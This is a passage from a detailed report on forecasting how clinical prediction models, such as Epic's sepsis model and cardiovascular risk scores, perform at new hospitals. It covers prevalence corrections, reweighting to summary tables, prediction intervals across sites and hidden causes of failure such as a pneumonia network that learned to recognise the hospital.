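Forecasts miss by 5 to 7 percentage points between Michigan and Oregon, where encounters were long, and by 5 to 10 points between Emory and MetroHealth, where they were short. The other forecasts miss by 10 to 26 points. A hospital that can choose among several published tests should therefore start from one whose patients stayed about as long as its own, rather than from the largest or most recent test. Four health systems are too few to estimate how much this usually helps.

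These forecasts also had an advantage that a real deployer would lack, because each site's threshold was set to keep sensitivity at 60%. The whole error therefore appears in the specificity. A deployer that adopted Michigan's threshold of 14 would have had to forecast both sensitivity and specificity.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Holding sensitivity and specificity fixed is only one way to use a local prevalence. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) compare it with two others, using an invented example loosely based on Alzheimer's disease and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease.

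In their example, a person develops the disease only if they have certain required causes and either the gene variant or an alternative cause, such as the effects of smoking. In the source population, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have the required causes and 15% have an alternative cause, all independently. About 11% develop the disease. Carriers develop it whenever they have the required causes, so a carrier's risk, which is the PPV of the gene test, is 30%.

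All three causes are more common in the target population, at 30%, 40% and 20%. Disease prevalence is about 18% and the true PPV is 40%. The analyst knows the new prevalence but not the reasons for it.

| | Carriers | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Risk in non-carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25% | 11% | 69.0% | 80.4% | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Target (true values) | 30% | 18% | 68.2% | 78.2% | 40.0% | 8.0% |
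| Forecast with predictive values fixed | 30% | 12% | 74.1% | 76.1% | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Forecast with accuracy fixed | 28% | 18% | 69.0% | 80.4% | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Forecast with proportional odds | 32% | 18% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 38.2% | 7.7% |

Holding the predictive values fixed means assuming that carriers and non-carriers have the same risks as before. Anyone who uses a published risk score unchanged makes this assumption. Here it gives a PPV ten points too low. With those risks, more than half the population would have to carry the variant to produce a prevalence of 18%, so an analyst who knows roughly how common the variant is can reject the assumption without following any patients.

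Holding accuracy (sensitivity and specificity) fixed, as in the Bayes calculation from the sepsis example, gives a PPV of 42.9%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a third method, proportional odds, for analysts who know only the new prevalence. It assumes that the odds of having each of the three causes changed by the same factor, and solves for the factor that produces the new prevalence. In this example the factor is 1.44 and the PPV is 38.2%.

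Proportional odds came closest on PPV, but the Bayes calculation came closer on sensitivity and specificity. The example also suits proportional odds, the new method, because the true odds of the three causes rose by fairly similar factors, from 1.3 to 1.6. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of change, and no method was best for every pattern. Assuming fixed predictive values gave exact results when only the marker became more or less common, while assuming fixed accuracy never did. Proportional odds did best when all the causes tended to rise and fall together, which the researchers think is common.

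Knowledge of the disease can settle the choice. For example, a rare inherited mutation that causes bowel cancer is about equally common everywhere, so a difference in cancer rates must come from other causes. High blood pressure as a marker for heart disease is the opposite case, because poverty and poor access to care can raise both blood pressure and the other causes of heart disease. If an analyst in the Alzheimer's example had assumed that the gene variant was equally common in both populations and that only the other two causes changed, by a common factor, the forecast PPV would have been about 42%.

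Assuming proportional odds would not have made MetroHealth's forecast accurate. Treating a sepsis alert at Michigan as the marker and lowering all three odds until the prevalence is 1.8% raises the specificity to 88% and gives a PPV between 8% and 9%. That is slightly better than 6% but still less than half the true figure. The method spreads the change in prevalence evenly over the causes and does not account for shorter hospital stays.

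For a model that outputs a risk rather than a yes or no, the usual correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the outcome's odds at the deployer's site to its odds at the developer's. If prevalence is 10% at the developer's hospital and 5% at the deployer's, this ratio is about 0.47. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which the correction lowers to 0.12, a risk of about 11%. To alert nurses at a true risk of 20%, the deployer would have to raise the threshold on the original scores to about 35%.

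Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that this correction is Bayes' rule in another form, so it is right only if the distribution of scores is unchanged both among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. It works on the output of any model, including one whose internal workings are secret. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also cite some evidence that it helps, from research on cardiovascular models in which an adjustment for prevalence made using a model less likely to be worse than not using it. But the correction keeps patients in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

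### Using the spread of local scores

To forecast the AUROC, a deployer needs to know how much its patients differ from one another, because similar patients are harder to rank. In *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016) give a formula for the AUROC that a hospital should expect if the model's predicted risks are correct for its patients. They call the result the model-based concordance.

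Consider two patients with predicted risks of 30% and 10%. If both predictions are right, the chance that only the first patient has the outcome is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, and the chance that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. If exactly one of them has the outcome, the model therefore has a 27 in 34 chance (79%) of having ranked them correctly. The formula adds up these chances over all pairs of patients:

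expected AUROC = sum of [higher risk × (1 − lower risk)] ÷ sum of [higher risk × (1 − lower risk) + lower risk × (1 − higher risk)]

Pairs with equal predicted risks count as half right. In a hospital where half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 30%, the expected AUROC is 0.66. If the two risks are 15% and 25%, the expected AUROC drops to 0.58, and if they are 5% and 35%, it rises to 0.73. The average risk is 20% in all three cases, so a deployer could not predict the difference from prevalence alone.

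The hospital needs the model's score for each of its patients, but not their outcomes. This mainly saves time, especially for a model that predicts death within several years. If the developer has published the model's coefficients, the hospital can calculate the scores from old records. For a proprietary model like Epic's, it has to run the software with the alerts hidden, and the scores have to be calibrated risks rather than arbitrary points. Average age and average blood pressure aren't enough, because the spread of risk depends on whether the oldest patients are also the ones with low blood pressure.

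The formula worked well for a model that used age, motor response and pupil reactions to predict death or severe disability six months after a brain injury. Researchers developed the model on 1,118 patients in an international drug trial, where its AUROC was 0.749. Risk varied more among the 1,041 patients in a similar North American trial, so van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues calculated that the AUROC should rise to 0.767. The observed AUROC was 0.779. Van Klaveren's thesis also reports a predicted AUROC of 0.746 and an observed AUROC of 0.745 for a heart failure model at the same hospitals in a later period. However, the patients had barely changed, so almost any method would have predicted the result accurately.

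In a third test, the formula gave a wrong forecast for a model of survival after treatment for blocked heart arteries. Performance was measured with a version of the AUROC for patients who die at different times. Predicted risks varied more among 3,986 Japanese patients than in the original trial, and the formula forecast an increase from 0.707 to 0.719. But the actual differences in risk between patients were smaller than the model predicted, about 79% of the expected size on a logarithmic scale. When van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues corrected the predictions for this, the figure fell to 0.684. The formula had therefore forecast a rise instead of a fall, and the hospitals needed years of follow-up to discover the error.

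The same thing happened on a larger scale with another brain injury model. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues fitted it to patients from 19 European centres and tested it on 3,135 patients from 36 centres elsewhere (*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, 2019). From the spread of risks, they expected an AUROC of 0.83. After they recalibrated the predictions using the patients' actual outcomes, the figure was 0.78. The model also greatly underestimated how many patients would die.

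A hospital cannot use the formula to predict a change in the risk at given inputs, but it can still use it to explain a disappointing result. If a local test gives an AUROC of 0.70 and the expected figure was also 0.70, the patients are harder to rank by risk. If the expected figure was 0.80, something is wrong with the predictions, and retraining might help.

### Reweighting the developer's patients

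A more general method makes the developer's patients resemble the deployer's. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, describe it for cases where two institutions cannot share patient records but can share a summary table. It has three steps:

1. The deployer draws up a table of its patients, with the prevalence of the outcome and the average of each characteristic, usually listed separately for patients with and without the outcome.
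2. The developer gives each patient in its own test data a weight, so that the weighted averages match the deployer's table. Many sets of weights may do this, and the developer picks the set closest to equal weights.
3. The developer calculates the AUROC and other measures on the weighted patients, so that a patient with a weight of 2 counts as two people.

With a single characteristic, this is equivalent to the case-mix correction for the wound infection model. Half the patients at the developer's hospital had diabetes, compared with a fifth at the deployer's, so each of the developer's patients with diabetes gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others gets 1.6. The weighted error rate is 18%, as before.

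The method becomes useful when there are dozens of characteristics. The deployer's table might show that 20% of patients have diabetes and 40% are over 70, without showing how many patients are in both groups. By keeping the weights as equal as possible, the developer in effect assumes age and diabetes are associated in the same way at both hospitals.

To split the table by outcome, a hospital must already know which of its patients had the complication and those patients' characteristics. For the wound infection model, the share of infected patients who have diabetes is the model's sensitivity, so a hospital that can supply that figure has already measured what it wanted to predict. If the table doesn't separate patients with the complication from those without it, the developer can correct for case mix but not for a change in how characteristics relate to the outcome.

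El-Hay and Yanover first tried the method on simulated data, in which a model's AUROC dropped from about 0.84 at the source to 0.73 at the target. Their table gave the average and variance of ten characteristics for each outcome group, but not the correlations between characteristics. The forecast was off by 0.011 on average when those correlations differed little between the two settings, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly, which is still much better than assuming no drop.

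In a harder test, on real stroke scores, El-Hay and Yanover weighted the British general practice records of women with an irregular heartbeat to match published tables from databases elsewhere. For one score, ATRIA, the 95% interval around the forecast covered the true AUROC in three of six databases. In two of the others, the forecast was closer to the true AUROC than the British figure was. General practices often fail to record fatal strokes, so El-Hay and Yanover had counted deaths as strokes in the British data. The outcome there therefore differed somewhat from the outcome in the other databases, and weighting cannot correct for that.

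The best evidence for the method comes from a later benchmark, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025). It used each of five large American data sources in turn to forecast performance in the other four. In 95% of the tests, the forecast was within 0.03 of the true value for AUROC and within 0.08 for calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. An AUROC error of 0.03 is small enough to be useful, given that the AUROC of Epic's version 2 varied by 0.10 among four health systems.

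The same researchers had described the method's failures in an earlier report on five American databases, *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*. They predicted five complications, such as seizures and fractures, in patients with depression. In one database 97% of the patients were 65 or older, and in another fewer than 1% were. The software gave no forecast for some pairs of databases, probably because too few patients in the source resembled those in the target. If the 2025 benchmark also left out such pairs, its error figures apply only to databases that overlap reasonably well.

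For models that used only age and sex, some forecasts were further from the actual AUROC in the new setting than the source AUROC was, so the developer would have done better to use the source AUROC unadjusted. In several of these cases, the software had withheld a forecast for a larger model that also used 84 facts about medical history. The populations probably differed in ways that a table of ages and sexes did not show. A deployer should therefore send a detailed table, even if the model has few inputs.

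The report also found that forecasts of the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes, were very accurate. This is less impressive because seizures were so rare that the score depends mostly on their prevalence, which is in the target's table. Only about 0.4% of patients in the largest commercial insurance database had a seizure, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.4% would have a Brier score of about 0.004.

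All five databases in that report used the same data format, the OMOP common data model, which gives diagnoses, drugs and procedures standard codes, and four of the five consisted of insurance records. "Hypertension" therefore meant much the same thing in every table. A hospital that records its data in its own way would first have to translate them, and a translation error would look to the developer like a difference between patients. The sepsis model would be harder still, because its inputs include vital signs and laboratory results that change by the hour, and the table would have to describe their timing as well as their averages. El-Hay and colleagues recommend the method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early, and they expect that real external validation will eventually be unavoidable.

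### What a summary table can miss

Two patient populations can have identical summary tables but different error rates. Suppose half the developer's patients are over 70 and half have diabetes, with no association between the two. The model is wrong about 50% of patients who are both over 70 and diabetic and about 10% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is 20%. At the deployer's hospital, half the patients are also over 70 and half have diabetes, but the patients over 70 are the same ones who have diabetes, so the true error rate is 30%. Because the two tables are identical, the developer leaves all the weights equal and forecasts 20%. Including the share of patients who are both over 70 and diabetic in the table would have corrected the forecast.

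Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, give conditions under which this kind of weighting is valid. They estimate an average outcome rather than a model's performance, but the same reasoning applies to an average error rate. They assume that patients with the same characteristics have the same outcomes in both populations. Under that assumption, the estimate is right if either the error rate is a simple sum of contributions from the items in the table, or the logarithm of how much more common each kind of patient is in the target population is a sum of this kind. Neither condition holds in the example of age and diabetes, where the extra errors come from the combination of the two.

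Sheng and colleagues offer an alternative for limited tables. The analyst proposes a more flexible description of how the populations differ and fits it to the published averages. A statistical test then checks whether the description is consistent with the table. The description can't have many more adjustable numbers than the table has entries, so it must stay simple if a hospital publishes only age and sex. The method also allows for error in the table, which matters if a small hospital calculates its averages from a few hundred patients.

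Matching the table exactly may also overcorrect. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) studies the related problem of using a target's summary table to improve a model's predictions there. One of its datasets contains daily sales of 50 products in ten shops. The shops differed slightly in almost every respect, including how sales depended on the season, so the assumption of stable risks did not hold. Zhang and Rothenhäusler treat such differences as partly random and adjust the model only part of the way towards the table, by an amount that depends on how noisy the table is and how much the settings differ. This improved predictions more consistently than full weighting did. They did not test whether a partial adjustment also gives better forecasts of performance, though a small or noisy table would be a problem there too.

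### Who can run the calculation

Reweighting requires individual patient records, which no model card or study report contains, so the developer must run the calculation using the deployer's table of averages. This is practical because the hospital sends only those averages and the developer keeps its own patient records private. But a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model would have to ask Epic for the forecast and could not repeat the calculation itself, and Epic has an interest in the result.

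The hospital can at least ask for some checks along with the forecast. The developer can send the weighted averages for the hospital to compare with its own table. In their depression report, El-Hay and colleagues accepted a match only if no characteristic differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The developer can also report how unequal the weights are. In El-Hay and Yanover's simulations, the average gap between the weights and equal weights grew about tenfold as the forecast error grew from 0.011 to 0.043, so very unequal weights are a reason for caution. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. Even the mild weights of 0.4 and 1.6 in the wound infection example make 1,000 patients equivalent to about 735 equally weighted ones, and if a few dozen unusual patients have most of the weight, the forecast is effectively a small study of those patients.

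## Putting an error range on the forecast

A calculation such as reweighting gives the deployer a single number. To decide whether that number is good enough, the deployer also needs to know how far off such forecasts usually are. It can estimate this from how much performance other models lost when they moved to new populations, or from how the same model performed at several other hospitals.

### How far published figures fall

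The largest record of this kind covers heart disease and stroke. Researchers at the Tufts Predictive Analytics and Comparative Effectiveness (PACE) Center collected 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015, then searched for every later test of them. Their report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, found no external validation for 807 of the models (58%). About half of the others had only one. The Logistic EuroSCORE had the most, with 94, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90, so a hospital that had read just one of those papers could have expected anything from chance-level to strong discrimination.

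External validation is rare in other fields too. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed 109 papers from all areas of medicine and found that only 18 (17%) had a model that was later validated externally. Clinicians were using the models from 17 papers, according to their authors, and four of those 17 models had been externally validated.

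The PACE researchers measured changes in AUROC from 0.5, the value for random ranking:

change = [(new AUROC − 0.5) − (original AUROC − 0.5)] ÷ (original AUROC − 0.5)

A fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%, because the model's lead over chance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27. The median loss across all the validations was 11.1%, which would lower a documented AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.77. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of newer AI models in intensive care, found a similar average fall of 0.037 between internal and external tests. But individual studies ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140, a far wider spread than random variation would produce.

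### Does it help to judge how similar the populations are?

A deployer might hope to improve on the average by comparing its own patients with the developer's. The PACE researchers tested such comparisons. For each validation, two clinicians independently compared the original and new populations on where the researchers recruited patients, the main inclusion and exclusion criteria, the treatment, the period, and the length of follow-up. The clinicians did not know the original AUROC or how common the outcome was in either population.

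Two populations counted as "closely related" if they came from the same dataset but from different periods or places. Populations from different datasets were "related" if the clinicians saw no clinically relevant differences between them, and "distantly related" if they saw any. The last column below applies the results to a documented AUROC of 0.80.

| Rating | Share of validations | Median change | Middle half of changes | Expected AUROC (middle half) |
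|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 7% | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.81) |
| Related | 51% | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81) |
| Distantly related | 42% | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.80) |

The ratings were right on average, and the differences between them are too large to be chance, but they are much less useful for a single forecast. A quarter of the distantly related tests showed no loss, while a quarter of the related ones lost more than 27.6%. The expected AUROC drops by only 0.04 from the best rating to the worst, which is less than the width of the middle half of results in any row.

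Most deployers can also ignore the first row. A hospital that buys a model from outside is not part of the developer's dataset, so the best rating it can get is "related".

The clinicians' judgments took a lot of expertise. The researchers originally planned to use one generic scale for all the models, but dropped it after showing their advisers how a model had performed on patients from a trial of beta blockers after heart attacks. The discussion turned to whether those patients were in the middle of a heart attack, had had one within the past month, or had lived with stable disease for years. A generic scale would have missed these differences, so cardiologists wrote a separate set of rules for each of ten conditions.

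Such details can matter a great deal. Many deaths from acute coronary disease happen in the first day or two, so a model built on patients arriving in the emergency department may do badly on patients who have survived long enough to reach a ward. Another model was built on heart attack patients who had all received clot-dissolving drugs. A summary table would also describe the patients in a later trial as "heart attack patients", but fewer than half of them had received the drugs, and some had joined the trial after leaving hospital. The model's performance fell by 24% on these patients.

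### The same ratings on new data

The PACE researchers also ran 158 validations themselves, testing 108 of the models on patient records from clinical trials. The losses were much larger than in the published literature, with a median of 30% for related populations and 55% for distantly related ones. An AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.71 and 0.64, respectively. A deployer relying on the table above would have expected 0.77 and 0.75.

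Trials admit a narrow range of patients, who are harder to rank, and this explains part of the loss. The researchers estimated this part with van Klaveren's formula for the expected AUROC. Measured against the expected AUROC, the losses were 11% and 33%. For acute coronary disease, case mix explained nearly all of the loss. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the formula gave 0.71. A hospital that had scored its own patients could have predicted that fall without knowing any outcomes. For models that predict who will develop heart disease in the general population, the formula would have predicted only about half of the loss.

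Published validations may also be too favourable. The losses were smaller when the model's developers reported the validation in their original paper, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Overall, predictions were no better calibrated in related populations than in distantly related ones. The typical gap between predicted and observed risk was half the average risk, so in a population with an average risk of 10%, predictions would typically be off by about five percentage points.

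Errors of that size can make a model worse than having no model. To check for this, the researchers used net benefit, which counts correctly flagged patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)] ÷ number of patients

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack and doctors want to treat anyone whose risk is above 5%. That threshold means they accept 19 unnecessary treatments to treat one patient who needs it, so each unnecessary treatment subtracts 1/19 of a point from the score and each needed one adds a point. Treating everybody scores 100 − 900 ÷ 19, or about 53 per 1,000 patients. A model that underestimates risk might flag only 250 patients, 60 of whom will have a heart attack. It scores 60 − 190 ÷ 19 = 50, so the doctors would do better to treat everybody.

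The researchers compared each model with treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever was better, at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the outcome rate. The model was beneficial or neutral at all three thresholds in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%), and harmful at one or more in the rest. Again, similarity made no significant difference.

The 17% reflects a strict standard, because a hospital normally uses one threshold and the researchers chose these three arbitrarily. The results for each threshold are more useful. With the threshold at the outcome rate, acute coronary models were beneficial in all 28 evaluations, and general-population models in 51 of 62. With the threshold at half the outcome rate, the general-population models were harmful in 41 of the 62. A deployer usually knows its threshold and can look up its outcome rate, so it can tell from summary facts alone whether the two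 are close, which is the safer case. When the threshold is close to the average risk, even a rough prediction moves some patients to the right side of it. When the threshold is far away, the default treatment is already right for most patients, and a poorly calibrated model mainly adds mistakes.

### Judging the quality of the original study

A reader with only the documents can still check whether the published AUROC is likely to be biased. PROBAST is a checklist for judging this from a prediction study's methods. The full version has 20 items and took the PACE researchers 45 minutes to an hour per model, so they made a short form that a research assistant could complete in about 15 minutes.

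The short form's six items cover how the study assessed the outcome, whether it had enough outcome events for the number of predictors, how it treated continuous measurements such as age, what it did about missing data, whether it chose predictors by testing them one at a time, and whether it corrected for overfitting. A model that failed any item counted as high risk. On a trial set of 102 models, the short form's rating matched the full checklist's for 98%.

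The median change in discrimination was −0.9% for low-risk models and −12% for high-risk ones. At the median, a low-risk model with a documented AUROC of 0.80 would barely change, and the middle half of results would fall between 0.78 and 0.81. A high-risk model with the same documented AUROC would drop to 0.76, and the middle half would fall between 0.70 and 0.81. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies, the gap between the two groups grew to 17 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 28).

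This is the best result in the report for anyone who has to work from papers. A likely explanation is that bad methods inflate the original figure, so some of the later "loss" is performance the model never had. However, only 20 of the 556 models with a validation were low risk, and 529 were high risk. The rating identifies a few models whose figures a reader can mostly trust, but it doesn't distinguish among the rest, which ranged from large losses to small gains. It also covers only AUROC, and a deployer can't apply it to a commercial product if the vendor hasn't described how it handled missing data or chose its predictors.

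### A developer's track record

If a vendor sells several models, a deployer can compare the vendor's earlier figures with the results of outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of five Epic models. The last column below measures the change from 0.5, as the PACE researchers did, and uses the midpoint of Epic's range for the sepsis model.

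| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC | Outside results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 15 | −3% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 7 | −13% |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 | −33% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 11 | −49% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 | −56% |

None of the five models did better in outside tests than Epic had reported, so a buyer of a sixth should expect some loss in performance. It is hard to estimate the size of that loss from five models, and a few of the large losses have particular causes. Two of the three end-of-life tests covered only cancer patients, who are more alike than patients in general. The third, on more than 200,000 people aged 65 or over, gave 0.82.

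All 11 outside results for version 1 of the sepsis model were below Epic's range, the highest being 0.72. That range described Epic's three sites and was far too narrow to forecast results at other sites.

### From four health systems to a fifth

When several sites have tested the same model, a deployer can estimate a range for its own site from the differences between them. This is called a prediction interval. A confidence interval is much narrower, because it shows only how precisely a study measured one site's performance, or the average of several sites. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give the usual formula:

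average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true performance between sites, and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer sites.

An AUROC can't be higher than 1, so values near 1 bunch together and the formula works badly on them. In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) simulated a thousand very large studies in each of many scenarios. The distribution of AUROCs was often lopsided, but a logit transformation, ln[AUROC ÷ (1 − AUROC)], brought it much closer to normal.

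Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. A fifth health system could use them as follows:

1. The four logits are 1.52, 1.73, 2.20 and 2.44. Their average is 1.97, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88.
2. The standard deviation of the four logits is 0.42. Nearly all of this is real variation between sites, because each study was large enough to measure its own AUROC to within about 0.01.
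3. The standard error of the average is 0.42 ÷ √4 = 0.21, and √(0.42² + 0.21²) = 0.47.
4. With four sites, t is 4.30, so the interval runs from 1.97 − 2.02 to 1.97 + 2.02. Converted back, this is an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.98.

Even after tests on 227,091 encounters, the formula can't rule out that the model would be useless at the next health system. Because the question is about health systems, the sample size is four, and the number of patients hardly matters. Ten times as many patients would have made the four AUROC estimates more precise but left them just as far apart.

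Four results are also too few to show how much sites vary in general. If the deployer knew that the true standard deviation was 0.42, it could use a multiplier of 1.96 and the range would be 0.74 to 0.95. The actual range is wider because these four systems may happen to be unusually alike. Partlett and Riley (2016) point out in *Random effects meta‐analysis* that treating the variation between studies as known may be inappropriate, especially when there are few studies.

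The lower limit also depends on a convention. The multiplier of 4.30 assumes two degrees of freedom, calculated as the number of sites minus two. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes this as a compromise between other proposals. Subtracting one instead gives three degrees of freedom and a range of 0.62 to 0.97, while subtracting four would leave none. Without the logit transformation, the range would be 0.65 to an impossible 1.09. A purchasing committee shouldn't give much weight to the difference between lower limits of 0.49 and 0.65, because the data can't show which is right.

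The middle of the forecast is steadier. The same calculation gives a 50% chance that the AUROC will be between 0.83 and 0.91, and about an 83% chance that it will be at least 0.80 (85% with three degrees of freedom). For a hospital whose minimum is 0.80, the 83% figure is more helpful than the full 95% range. Two later results, 0.86 at Tufts Medicine (reported by Tuttle and colleagues) and 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, were between 0.83 and 0.91.

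Snell, Hua and colleagues extend this to several requirements at once. They called a model's performance good if its AUROC was at least 0.7 and its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. (A slope below 1 means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.) A model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg had only a 3% chance of good performance in a new population, even after it was adjusted to the local average risk. A hospital that looked only at the averages would have thought the model nearly good enough, because its AUROC averaged 0.69 over 12 studies and its calibration was excellent on average.

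### What more sites would add

The next table shows how the range would narrow if more sites had tested version 2 and the average and spread had stayed the same.

| Sites tested | Multiplier (t) | 95% range for the next site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 0.01 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 0.75 to 0.94 |

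The first few extra sites narrow the range most. Adding the actual results from Tufts Medicine and Mass General Brigham to the original four gives a range of 0.72 to 0.95, slightly narrower than the table's figure for six sites because both results were close to the average. This range is only a rough guide because it mixes results from a standard version of the model with results from locally tuned ones.

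Three sites are too few to give a useful error range, even if their results agree. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites for version 2. If the third result was halfway between those two, the 95% range for the AUROC at a new site is 0.50 to 0.97. A developer that wants its documents to support forecasts would do better to test at 10 hospitals with 3,000 patients each than at three hospitals with 10,000 each.

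The formula also assumes that the new site belongs to the same family as the tested ones. That assumption failed for version 1. The 11 results that Patel and colleagues collected give a range of 0.49 to 0.78. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured version 1 at four health systems and got 0.84 at one of them, well above that range. Nine of the 11 results came from a single hospital network and the other two from Michigan, so they were closer to two independent sites than to 11.

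Even when its assumptions hold, a particular 95% interval may cover more or less than 95% of the possible new sites. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole analysis. The pooled average in the middle of the interval has a deeper problem. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that it usually doesn't describe any definite group of patients outside the pooled sample when the tested populations differ in ways that affect the model's errors.

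### Can hospital characteristics narrow the range?

Beyond about 10 sites, most of the range's remaining width comes from real variation between hospitals, which testing more of them won't remove. Some models vary less. *COMBIO* (2026) tested a fixed formula based on routine blood tests in American intensive care units. The formula's AUROC for predicting death had a median of 0.703 across 112 hospitals, and half of the hospitals were between 0.674 and 0.725. Only about 55% of the variation was real rather than due to chance. The next hospital in that database could forecast the formula's AUROC quite well, though the formula is a fairly weak predictor.

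*Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* found that a model with an AUROC of 0.67 at one American children's hospital had a median AUROC of 0.65 at the others. The first hospital's figure was a good forecast of the median, but AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.53 to 0.74.

A deployer could narrow its range if it knew at which kinds of hospital the model does worse. Lou, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk*, looked for such a pattern at 45 American hospitals. Their model predicts which surgical patients will need blood, so that staff can test their blood type in advance. It did well at nearly all of the hospitals, with a median AUROC of 0.929 and half of them between 0.915 and 0.946. This may be partly because one of its inputs is each hospital's own past transfusion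 rate for the operation.

Lou and colleagues compared each hospital's results with its number of operations, the complexity of its patients and procedures, its transfusion rate and how well it followed transfusion guidelines. Hospitals with more operations tended to have a higher AUROC. The correlation was 0.46, so the number of operations accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Performance was also less consistent at small hospitals, perhaps partly because it was measured on fewer transfusions. The main result was the reduction in the share of patients who would need a blood test, compared with the usual method. This reduction was between 15 and 25 percentage points at half of the hospitals, and none of the characteristics significantly predicted how large it would be at a given hospital.

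For sepsis, the nine-hospital study of version 1 found worse performance where sepsis was more common. The University of Michigan's summary suggests this may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness in sicker patients. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from the researchers. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, where the rate was about 4% to 8%, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 with no clear pattern. One hospital with a rate of 6.5% had the 0.60, and another with 8.2% had 0.70. A hospital with an unusually high sepsis rate would have had good reason to expect worse performance, but one with an ordinary rate could not have used it to narrow the forecast.

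## Causes of failure that documents rarely reveal

Hospital characteristics such as size and sepsis rate explain little of the difference in a model's performance between hospitals. Part of the rest comes from what the model has learned, how staff record data and how they use its output. Developers seldom describe these causes and sometimes don't know about them.

Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of failed transfer into experimental and inherent ones. Developers can avoid the experimental causes, which are overfitting, mismatched definitions, use of the model for the wrong question, and information leaks. The inherent causes come from the way clinical data arise. The things that cause a disease are more common in some places than others, and each hospital has its own way of working. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures which group does more damage, but they suspect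 the inherent causes do.

An information leak occurs when the training data contain facts that staff won't have when they use the model. Suppose a developer takes sepsis patients' records only up to the moment sepsis begins, but takes everyone else's records for the whole stay. The full-stay records include events that usually happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, and the model can learn to recognise those. A careful reader could spot this leak if the developer explained exactly how it cut the records, but the causes below are harder to find in documentation.

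### A network that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

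A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. When each hospital was tested separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The network did better on the mixture because it could tell the hospitals apart, and an X-ray from Mount Sinai was far more likely to show pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

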